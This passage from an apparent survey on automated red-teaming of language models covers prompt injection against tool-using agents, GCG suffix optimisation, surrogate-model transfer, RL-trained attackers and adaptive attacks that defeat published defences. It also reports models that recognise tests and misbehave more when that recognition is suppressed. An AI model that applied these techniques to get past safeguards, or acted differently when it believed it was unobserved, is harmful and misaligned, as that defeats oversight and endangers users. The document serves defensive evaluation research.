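Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, tested the effect of family more directly. Their targets were AI agents using tools to do office tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, Slack, travel booking and banking. The attacker wrote malicious instructions and planted them in content the agent would read, such as a bill or a web page. The attack succeeded if the agent completed the attacker's task, for example by sending money to the wrong account.

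Zhu and Yang trained the attacker by comparing alternative versions of an attack and rewarding the one that led the agent further along a known sequence of harmful steps. Their main experiment set a Qwen attacker against a Qwen agent. They then changed the target to a Gemma agent and tried attackers from both families, which covered three of the four possible combinations:

| Attacker | ASR against Qwen3-4B | ASR against Gemma-3-12B |
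|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | not tested | 23.8% |

The Gemma target was more vulnerable to the Qwen attacker than to the attacker from its own family. The Qwen attacker also led it through more of the harmful steps, an average of 45.2% compared with 38.2% for the same-family attacker. Zhu and Yang conclude that the attacker's capability matters more than whether it shares a family with the target.

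Their results show that a same-family attacker is not always the best choice, but they don't show that family has no effect. The Qwen attacker came from a newer generation than the Gemma one and may simply have been better at the task. The difference of 5.5 percentage points is also small for a test with 141 held-out cases. The average gives the four parts of the simulated workplace equal weight, even though travel contributed only 14 of those cases.

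Testing the missing combination, the Gemma attacker against the Qwen target, would help to separate the effect of family from that of skill. If family has no effect and the two attackers differ in skill by the same amount on the logit scale against either target, the other three results imply that the Gemma attacker would succeed in about 35% of cases. A lower rate would suggest that attackers have an advantage against targets from their own family, and a higher rate that they have a disadvantage. The answer would still rest on two families and one attacker from each.

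In the same experiments, a larger capability gap did not always make attacks on agents more successful. Zhu and Yang ran the same attacker against Qwen targets of different sizes. The ASR was 0.1% for the smallest target, with 0.6 billion parameters, 41.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 18.7% for the 14-billion-parameter one. A chatbot fails as soon as it gives a harmful answer, but an agent may have to carry out several steps correctly for the attack to succeed. A very weak agent can therefore look safe because it can't finish the attacker's task.

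Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment contained more families, including four pairings in which attacker and target shared a developer: DeepSeek, Google, xAI and Alibaba. Their headline success rate of 97.14% can't be used to compare pairings. It means that 68 of the 70 requests reached the maximum harm score in at least one of the 36 combinations of attacker and target. The results by target varied much more:

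| Target | Requests with a maximum-harm reply | Attacker from the same developer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% | Qwen3 235B |
| GPT-4o | 61% | none |
| o4-mini | 34% | none |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | none |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% | none |

The three targets that faced an attacker from their own family have the highest rates, but this does not establish that such attackers have an advantage. Qwen3 30B gave a maximum-harm reply to 50 of the 70 requests, but the attacker from its own family reached that score on only nine requests across all nine targets, so attackers from other families must account for at least 41 of the 50. Differences in safety training could explain the whole pattern. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, was already one of the laxer models when the researchers asked it the harmful questions directly.

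*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) used a single attacker, Claude Haiku 4.5, against eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. As in Zhu and Yang's test, the attacker planted instructions in content that an agent would read, this time across 24 simulated business services. The two Anthropic models were near opposite ends of the range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, at 32.1%, while Haiku itself had 79.5%. The three GPT-5.4 models fell between 63.7% and 72.6%, and the three Gemini models between 78.6% and 81.4%. These rates include partial successes.

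The two Claude models differed more than any two models from the other developers, so knowing that attacker and target are related would not have helped to predict the result. Dingeto and Leeney attribute the difference to safety training. Sonnet is also more capable than Haiku, but capability alone can't explain the ranking, because the smallest GPT-5.4 model was the most resistant of the three. Haiku's figure is probably inflated, because the researchers had kept only scenarios in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly worked. The experiment used only one attacker, so it can't separate a family effect from the targets' own strengths.

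### Differences in style

Attackers from different families could find different failures even if they succeed equally often. Dingeto and Leeney have some evidence about this from a detector they built to catch malicious instructions before an agent reads them. They trained it on 660 attacks by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, together with 3,070 harmless examples. Then they tested it on attacks by the same two models and by two models from other developers:

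| Author of the attacks | Share detected | 95% confidence interval | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Claude models used in training | 99.2% | 97.7% to 100% | 133 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.5% | 81.4% to 89.6% | 269 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 90.0% | 83.3% to 95.6% | 90 |

The detector missed about one of the 133 Claude attacks but 39 of the 269 GPT-5.4-mini attacks. The GPT attacks must have differed in wording or structure from those the detector had learned to recognise. The test measured whether the detector caught an attack, not whether the attack worked on an agent, so the GPT attacks were not necessarily stronger.

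The comparison also doesn't fully isolate family. The detector was trained on other attacks by both Claude models, so its lower scores on the non-Claude models may reflect unfamiliarity with the attackers rather than a difference in family. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers would need to test it on a Claude model that had not contributed to the training data. The test sets differed too. All 133 Claude attacks came from four business services that were not in the detector's training data, which should have made them harder to catch.

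Dingeto and Leeney produced a drop of similar size by changing the kind of attack. When they left one of three attack types out of the training data, the detector caught 82% to 89% of attacks of that type. Adding an attacker from another family may therefore widen a test about as much as adding a new type of attack. This matters most to a developer that trains its filters on attacks by its own models, because its tests could show near-perfect detection while attacks by other models get through more often.

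### Errors that models share

Researchers have more data on how often models make the same mistakes in ordinary tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures, across a large number of models, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Two Llama models, one of them probably an image-reading version of the other, chose the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Models with shared characteristics generally agreed more often.

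But unrelated models can make the same errors. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced a connection between the models. More accurate models also had more closely correlated errors, especially when both models in a pair were accurate. If the same is true of weaknesses to attack, switching families gives a red team less independence as models improve.

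Two other studies found that shared errors extend across whole groups of models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong answers, and if the models had chosen among them at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of the models. The actual share varied widely, and on some questions all 37 chose the same answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

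Correlated errors are a serious problem for voting. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Correlated errors matter less to a red team, because it can run every proposed attack and see which ones work. It needs only one attacker to find a failure, so a second attacker can be useful even if it mostly repeats the first one's mistakes.

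Exam errors are only indirect evidence about attacks. Two models that give the same wrong answer on an exam may respond differently to flattery or to an instruction hidden in an email. The studies make it plausible that models from the same family have more in common than models from different families, but they can't show whether a model from the target's own family or one from another family is the better attacker.

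### A comparison that would settle the question

To find out, researchers could extend Panfilov and colleagues' model with one more term:

logit(ASR) = target effect + β × capability gap + γ × same-family indicator

Each ASR in this equation is for one attacker against one target. The target effect is a separate number for each target that captures how hard that target is to break in general, for example because of its safety training. It prevents the unusual robustness of a family such as Llama 2 from making related models look like poor attackers. The coefficient β measures how much success rises with the capability gap. The indicator is 1 if attacker and target belong to the same family and 0 otherwise, so γ measures the difference between same-family and different-family attackers that remains after adjusting for capability.

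A negative γ would mean that relatives succeed less often than equally capable outsiders, as expected if they share the target's blind spots, while a positive γ would mean that they succeed more often, perhaps because they can guess how the target will respond. If outsiders succeed on 30% of requests, equally capable relatives would succeed on about 21% with a γ of −0.5 and about 41% with a γ of 0.5. An estimate close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, would mean that a red team can ignore family when it wants the highest success rate.

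The result would be convincing only if each target faced attackers from both its own family and other families, with overlapping levels of ability. All attackers would need the same methods and number of attempts, and the researchers would have to remove the attackers' refusals. The judge should come from outside both families. In one of Dingeto and Leeney's checks, GPT-5.4 re-judged 178 attempts in which Claude Haiku had been attacker, target and judge. The two judges disagreed about harm in 14 attempts, and in 11 of those GPT-5.4 found harm where Haiku had not. A judge that misses more failures in models from its own family would lower the measured success of same-family attacks and make γ look more negative than it is.

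Qwen3 235B's poor performance suggests giving each attacker its own effect as well, to capture skill or role confusion that MMLU-Pro doesn't measure. The capability gap would then be redundant, because it is the attacker's score minus the target's on the logit scale. Researchers could still estimate γ by checking whether each attacker does unusually well or badly against models from its own family, given its results against other models. The Qwen–Gemma experiment would allow this comparison on a small scale if it included the fourth combination.

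A yes-or-no indicator also ignores how closely two models are related. Researchers could replace it with a similarity measure, such as the overlap in predicted words that Wu and colleagues calculated, and treat a model attacking a copy of itself as a separate case. They would also need many families. Hundreds of pairs built from 22 models are not independent observations, since one unusual model affects every pair it appears in.

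Even a precise estimate of γ would cover only how often attacks succeed. Suppose a same-family attacker and a different-family attacker each break 40 of 100 test cases. Together they might break only the same 40, or as many as 80. To measure what the different-family attacker adds, researchers would have to publish results for each case and count the ones that only it broke. They should compare that count with the number of new cases broken by a second run of the same-family attacker, because more attempts also find more failures.

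### The price of an open-weight attacker

In AISI's and CAISI's comparisons, the open-weight GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by roughly four to six months. A lag in months doesn't translate directly into a success rate, but the capability relation can give a rough estimate of how much a weaker attacker lowers it. If a closed attacker scored 85% on MMLU-Pro and the best available open-weight one scored 80%, the difference would be 0.35 on the logit scale. With the median slope of 1.73, the weaker attacker's odds of success would be about 45% lower, which would reduce an ASR of 31% to 20%. With a slope of about 1, as for o3, the odds would be about 30% lower.

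The outsider would have to make up this loss by being different from the target. In the same example, with the median slope, γ would have to be below −0.6 for the open-weight outsider to succeed more often than a closed relative of the target. No experiment described here shows an effect that large. The comparison also assumes that the red team can get the closed model to attack at full strength, which is easier for the developer than for anyone else.

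The capability gap between attacker and target also depends on the target's age. A new open-weight model may be weaker than the latest closed models but stronger than many already in products, so Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open-weight model comes out.

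## What access to weights adds

A red team can make up for an open-weight attacker's lower general ability by training it to attack. The weights of the target, or of a surrogate for it, are also useful. Which weights a team uses is a separate choice from the attacker's family. A developer could use an outside model as the attacker and have full access to its own target, and an outside team could train its attacker but have only black-box access to the target.

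### The target's weights

A red team that can only send queries can see whether an attack succeeded, but often not how close a failed attack came to succeeding. With the target's weights, the team can measure this and work out which changes to the input would bring the attack closer to success.

The usual measure is the token-forcing loss. The team chooses some words that it wants the target to produce, usually the opening of a reply that agrees to a harmful request. If those words consist of the tokens t₁ to t_T and the input is x, the loss is:

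L(x) = −[ln p(t₁ | x) + ln p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + ln p(t_T | x, t₁, …, t_T₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the model gives to a desired token after reading the input and the desired tokens before it. The loss is therefore the negative sum of the log-probabilities, and a lower loss means that the desired words are more likely. The probability of producing all of them is e^(−L). Two tokens are enough for an example:

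| | First token | Second token | Loss | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| After the search | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for lowering this loss, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a short run of tokens, called a suffix. Because text is made of whole tokens, the search can't adjust a word slightly in a better direction and has to replace one token with another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a suffix of 20, there are about 640,000 possible single replacements, far too many to test at every step.

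GCG estimates which replacements would help by using the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to small changes in the input. The estimate is rough because replacing a token is not a small change, so GCG calculates the true loss for a sample of the most promising replacements and keeps the best one. Then it repeats the process from the new suffix. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, and it also worked on 84 of 100 held-out requests.

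Access to weights also lets a red team inspect activations, the model's internal activity as it processes text. Activations can show whether the target has recognised a test, which might make it behave better than it would in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic found such recognition in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity, without the model mentioning it, at a rate of 6.5%. The model stated it in words at a rate of 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common in both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6.

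Apollo Research and OpenAI jointly found a similar result with o3. When they removed reasoning in which the model speculated about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Apollo Research's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in wider access, but the experiments support its argument that testing a model only through queries can make it look safer than it is. The experiments concern misconduct that a model starts itself, so the effect on jailbreaks may be smaller or larger.

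### Why a low loss is not yet a successful attack

In the example above, 0.72 is the probability that the reply opens with the desired words. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that began to comply would continue, and it often does, but it may also then refuse or produce something vague or wrong. A suffix can even lower the loss by distracting the model from the request. Zou and colleagues point out that an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke would make an agreeable opening more likely without leading to a harmful reply. They reduced this risk by having the desired opening restate the request.

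A high loss doesn't prove that an attack failed, because a harmful reply can open in many ways other than the desired text. The loss also depends on the length of that text. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a loss of 3.16 and a joint probability of only 4%, yet a model that always chooses its most likely token would produce all thirty.

A search can also overfit its attack to the request used for optimisation. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write attack algorithms, tested three existing gradient methods against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that filters unsafe messages. Each method was optimised on a single harmful request, where the losses were between 0.01 and 0.03. On 40 other requests, the losses were between 0.91 and 1.23, and the ASR per request was between 30% and 48%, with the lowest ASR for the method that had the lowest loss on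 the original request.

### A surrogate's weights

If the target's weights are closed, a red team can compute the loss on a surrogate and send the resulting attack to the target. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two sets of models fine-tuned from Llama, and tried them on closed models with 388 harmful requests. These are their success rates per request:

| Closed target | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
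|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The PaLM 2 figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers checked eight replies from that model and counted a success if any was harmful. All five targets are long out of date, so the table is mainly useful as possible evidence of why attacks transfer.

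Zou and colleagues suspected that attacks developed on Vicuna worked so well against GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies, a form of distillation. They proposed testing this by training similar students of Claude and GPT-4. They also found that suffixes optimised on Llama models that had learned from Claude's replies had the highest average success across a group of closed models, which is consistent with the idea that a surrogate's teacher matters. But we can't tell from an average whether those suffixes worked best against Claude in particular. Distillation from ChatGPT also wouldn't explain the 66% success rate against Google's PaLM 2, so models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses.

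A surrogate is therefore more useful when it is related to the target, even if being related is a drawback for an attacker. This fits the earlier finding that adversarial prompts transfer better between models in the same line of descent. A red team testing a closed model could sensibly choose an attacker from a different family and a surrogate as close to the target as it can find, such as an open-weight model from the same developer or a model distilled from the target.

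The team also has to decide when to stop optimising. In one run by Zou and colleagues, the loss on the surrogates fell steeply for the first half of the search and then levelled off. Success against the closed models rose during the first half, then fell as the suffix became more specialised to the surrogates. The suffix with the lowest surrogate loss can therefore be a worse attack on the real target.

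Transfer of this kind seems to have become harder. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that optimised gibberish strings still work but now transfer less well from open models to closed ones, because developers' private training methods have diverged. The episode's summary gives no figures for the decline.

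### The attacker's own weights

GCG produces a fixed string. A red team that has the attacker's weights can instead train the attacker to write attacks, which may depend less on the details of one model. In reinforcement learning, the attacker proposes attacks, the harness runs them on a target and scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely. The team can then run the same trained attacker privately against successive releases.

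Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to work backwards from a behaviour, such as a harmful reply, to prompts likely to have caused it. Most of the computation for the search happens during training, so the trained models can quickly propose prompts for a new behaviour.

#### Learning to attack a strong target

Training works only if the attacker sometimes succeeds. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when it doesn't. The attacker was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and the targets were AI agents in AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. The attacker wrote instructions, which the researchers hid in material the agent would read, and it succeeded if the agent carried them out.

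The training algorithm compares a group of K attempts at the same test case. If all of them fail, or all succeed, it has no difference to learn from. When each attempt has an independent chance s of succeeding, the probability that a group contains both outcomes is:

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

When each of a group's ten attempts has a 5% chance of success, about 40% of groups are useful, but this falls to about one in a thousand when the chance is 0.01%. The untrained attacker found no successful attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, and its attack success rate stayed at 0% after training directly against either model.

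Yin and colleagues solved this by training the attacker against easier models first. They started with GPT-5-nano, moved to Luna and finished with Terra. With ten attempts per case, the finished attacker broke 93.8% of the 560 test cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. The choice of steps mattered. An attacker that trained on GPT-5-nano before Luna broke 87.5% of the cases against Luna, but one that trained on GPT-4o-mini before Luna broke only 1.4%. An attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra broke 1.6% of the cases against Terra. Before each step, a red team can check with little effort whether the current attacker sometimes succeeds against the next target.

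The researchers then tried the finished attacker on six models that it had never trained against:

| New target | ASR per attempt | ASR per test case, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

Before training, the same attacker had broken no cases on five of these models and 0.2% on Muse-Spark-1.2, from Meta, so almost all of its success came from training. Many cases must also have been much harder to break than others. If every attempt against GPT-6-Luna had the same independent 21.4% chance of succeeding, ten attempts would have broken about 91% of the cases instead of 47.3%.

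A trained attacker can be related to a target by descent or through the models it practised on. Yin and colleagues' attacker descends from Qwen but practised only on GPT models. It did best against DeepSeek, which it wasn't related to in either way. It also did better against the Qwen target than against GPT-6-Luna, even though the Qwen target had special training to resist hidden instructions. The ranking may mostly reflect how robust the targets are, but it gives no sign that either connection decides whether an attack transfers. Three of the targets are "flash" models, a label developers usually give to faster, cheaper versions, and the same developers' strongest models might have resisted the attacks better.

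The attacker was also a useful starting point for further training. Training it against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the share of cases it broke on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without any more training, it then broke 73.9% on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, although Meta had reported that this version was more resistant to such attacks. The original attacker broke 22.0% on Muse-Spark-1.3.

#### What carries over to another model

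Yin and colleagues moved the attacker itself, which could write new attacks, whereas Wallace and colleagues replayed finished attacks on other defenders, and those often failed. This difference may be why the results of Yin and colleagues look more encouraging, since an attacker may have learned something general even if few of its individual attacks work elsewhere.

*DACE* (2026) supports this explanation. It took an attacker trained against open-weight models and tested it on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. Without search, the trained attacker gained less than two percentage points over its untrained version on each model, or about six requests. When used within four automated search methods, which generate and refine many candidates, it gained between 4.06 and 10.94 points, or 13 to 35 requests, across all eight combinations of method and target. Training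 appears to have given it better initial guesses, which the search could adapt to the new target. The gains are still modest, so the search remains important.

Other work finds transfer in simpler settings. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a program that learns which kinds of attack instruction to try. Versions trained against Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B each worked on the other model without retraining and outperformed WildTeaming, an existing method that does not learn which instructions to try. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) reports that ordinary open-weight models can learn effective attacks on other agents just by interacting with their environment.

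Training can make an attacker more successful without making its attacks more varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3-8B more successful, even at goals it had not practised and under a different scoring method. But the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained versions. Rewarding variety sometimes helped, but it also made training unstable and ruined some runs. A red team that relies on one trained attacker may therefore collect many examples of the same few weaknesses. It could also use the untrained version, or an attacker from another family, to find others.

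### What a white-box result proves

A successful white-box attack proves that a model fails on a particular input, but not that someone could find that input without the weights or that it would get through a product's filters. In 2023, Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude 2's chat interface seemed to block some messages before the model could answer them, while the developer interface did not. The same attack on the same model could therefore have different results in different products.

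A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and in some white-box attacks, a red team with the weights alters those numbers directly. Zou and colleagues found such attacks fairly easy to construct, but the altered numbers usually match no real token, so a user could not type them. These attacks can reveal that safety training has hidden a behaviour without removing it, though they provide little evidence of what a customer could make the product do.

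A red team can learn about the product only by replaying the attack on it. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 of 100 test cases against the bare model but on only five against the finished product. A customer using that attack would succeed about 5% of the time. The gap shows how much the product depends on its filters, and how exposed it would be if someone found a way around them.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, describes an automated attack that gets past the strongest filters in commercial use without access to weights, gradients or the filters' scores. A white-box success can therefore be an early warning of a failure that someone will later find through queries. If the developer publishes the weights, the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks mostly disappears, because every attacker then has white-box access and can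 run the model without the filters.

A failed white-box attack is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed black-box one, because a team with the weights can do everything a team without them can do, and more. For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain weakness, and that a black-box test would find it 40% of the time and a white-box test 90% of the time. The chance that the weakness exists falls to about 38% if the black-box test finds nothing, but to about 9% if the white-box test finds nothing.

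Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators miss fewer dangers when they have deeper access. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* adds that inspecting a model can show whether it behaves well for the right reason, which gives more assurance about its behavior in untested situations.

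But access to weights is only as useful as the method that exploits it. Zou and colleagues tried four gradient methods on the same Llama 2 model to make it produce exact harmful sentences. Two older methods never succeeded and a third succeeded on 3% of the sentences, while GCG succeeded on 57%. A team that had the weights but only the older methods would have concluded that the model was robust. The method also matters for attacks that use queries. Yin and colleagues' attack success rate against GPT-5.6-Luna was 0% or 93.8%, depending on how they trained the attacker. A red team that reports a failed attack should therefore also show that the same method, with the same budget, can break a comparable model.

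### Who gets white-box access to a closed model

The documented examples of white-box work on closed frontier models come mainly from their developers, such as Anthropic's study of the activations of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Outside testers usually get less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access that eight companies gave before releasing particular models:

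- OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai offered, at most, an interface to a version without safety training or filters.
- Google DeepMind offered black-box access to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off.
- Anthropic gave AISI and Apollo Research early versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 through an interface.
- The list has no outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

None of the entries mentions access to weights, gradients or activations. Removing filters and refusals makes a test more demanding, but it doesn't give the tester white-box access. In a more recent case that OpenAI disclosed, AISI tested OpenAI's models with their cyber filters off to measure what the models could do, but this wasn't white-box access either. Apollo Research's project with OpenAI went further than ordinary queries because it involved editing o3's reasoning, though that doesn't require the tester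 to have the weights.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes activations, gradients and token scores among its examples of adequate access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not specify what "appropriate" access means in practice. They class full white-box access as one of the code's "more innovative" options, beyond the current state of the art. Evaluators also have little time. AISI and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

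Much of this access is voluntary. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who could fine-tune a model or study its filters would learn how to defeat them, and even token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run some white-box tests through a controlled interface without giving them the weights, backed by confidentiality agreements and records of what each evaluator does. Tools exist that would protect both sides' secrets during such tests, but they need to become more efficient for large models. Until developers offer such access, an outside team can train its own attacker and search for attacks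 on surrogate models, but it can test a closed target only through queries.

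## How an attacker works on a target it can only query

An attacker without access to the target's weights has to learn about the target from its replies. As in the PIN exercise, the attacker proposes an input, reads the target's response and the judge's verdict, and revises its attack. It submits a final attempt when it rates an attack as good enough or runs out of queries.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) divides this loop into four steps: propose candidates, score them, select the best and update the search. The same steps describe a gradient search such as GCG, a trained attacker and a person typing into a chat window. They differ mainly in who or what proposes the next candidate and what feedback the proposer gets.

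Useful feedback is hard to get when the target returns only text. If the judge reports only success or failure, all failed attempts look alike and the search is little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore used a second model as a critic in their query-only search, which commented on the target's response and scored each attempt from 1 to 10. GPT-Red sometimes gets more information, because its harness shows it everything the target did after reading the attack, along with feedback from judge models.

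PAIR and TAP, two of the methods in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, date from 2023 and were early templates for attackers of this kind. PAIR revises a message in a single chain. TAP uses a tree, in which the attacker writes several revisions at each step and the method drops the weak ones. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* notes that the attackers in such methods, which have to discover their own tactics by trial and error, tend to find a narrow range of successful attacks.

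### Independent attempts and sequential refinement

A red team with 50 queries can have the attacker make 50 separate attempts, or let it read each result before making the next. The second approach can be far more efficient when each reply narrows the search. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red finds a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly splitting the remaining possibilities into groups. If each reply ruled out half of them, 14 replies would be enough to find one PIN among 10,000, while 14 separate random guesses would have about a 0.14% chance of finding it.

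Wallace and colleagues also compared sequential refinement with independent attempts on the instruction-conflict tasks from *IH-Challenge*. The attacker was an internal helpful-only model without special attack training, and the target was a GPT-5-series model. For the same number of queries, sequential refinement broke more test cases, and its lead was clearest when the number of queries was large. Independent attempts also improved with more queries, so omitting that baseline would overstate the benefit of refinement.

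Feedback can help even if the attacking model never sees its earlier attempts. *Adaptive Instruction Composition* used Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker and gave it instructions assembled from a large public collection of harmful requests and tactics. In one condition, a program chose the instructions at random. In the others, a small neural network learned from the judge's verdicts which combinations to try. Each condition ran for 10,000 attempts, and these are the success rates per attempt:

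| Target | Random choice | Learned choice, more exploration | Learned choice, more exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The program blocked each combination after it had worked, so the network could not raise its score by repeating one and had to learn which kinds of instruction worked against the target. Mixtral comes from the same developer as Mistral 7B, but feedback also helped it against both Llama models.

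Two attacks that use the same number of queries can differ in cost, because an attacker that refines its work has to reread its earlier attempts. If each attempt adds 1,000 tokens to the record, the attacker will have reread 300,000 tokens by its 25th attempt, while independent attempts reread none. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed and cached, which reduces the difference. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) therefore reports the tokens spent on attacks separately from those spent on planning what to try next, and also reports the share of the planner's input that was cached.

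An attacker that refines its attempts can also keep working on a bad idea. A red team can limit this by running several separate sessions, each with a few rounds of refinement. Nasr and colleagues trained one of their attackers this way, with 32 sessions of five rounds, or 160 attempts, for each test case.

How a team scores a session also affects the result. Nasr and colleagues used the best of the five attempts, which indicates whether a persistent attacker would get through. GPT-Red's harness discards every intermediate attempt and runs the final attack on the target again in a new run, which indicates how reliable the attack is. Suppose an attack works in 20% of runs because the target's replies vary. It would succeed about 67% of the time under best-of-five scoring, but only 20% of the time under final-run scoring.

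### Attacks adapted to the defence

Developers often test a new defence on a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general attack method on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that neither test shows much, because real attackers can study a defence and adapt their attacks to it. Developers therefore need to test a defence against attacks adapted to it. Testers in computer security have long followed this principle, and assume that the attacker knows how the system works.

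The researchers tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks came from a model trained by reinforcement learning. Others came from an evolutionary search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote promising earlier attacks. They also ran a gradient attack on one defence.

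| Defence | How it works | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
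| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the agent's actions | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden test to detect tampering | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The table is useful for comparing each defence with its own earlier results, but not for ranking the defences, because the benchmarks and goals differ between rows. For example, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 2% of the time, while the adapted search succeeded 96% of the time in the same kind of simulated workplace.

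The search reached a 76% success rate against MELON without any information about how the defence worked. When the researchers described the defence to the attacker, it quickly found a way to make the target behave differently in MELON's two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. A red team comparing two attackers would therefore get a misleading result if only one of them had been given a description of the target's defences.

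These tests were deliberately generous to the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed it had plenty of computing power and gave it the filters' confidence scores, which a customer might not see. The 96% success rate therefore shows that a determined attacker can break the defence, but not how often the defence would fail in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters still help to stop unsophisticated attackers. They also point out that even a strong test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

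People were still better attackers than the search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a selected subset of the challenges, the search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one automated method, so it doesn't show that a typical person would do better.

Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked a target built on the same model in the Model Armor test, and Llama models in the MELON and Meta-SecAlign tests. It did well in both situations. The results show that a capable attacker can break a target from a different family, but they can't show whether sharing a family helped, because the defences differed. Such an attacker would have missed most of these failures if it had only replayed a list of old attacks, so a red team should make sure its attacker can adapt before worrying about which family it comes from.

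### GPT-Red, a same-family attacker

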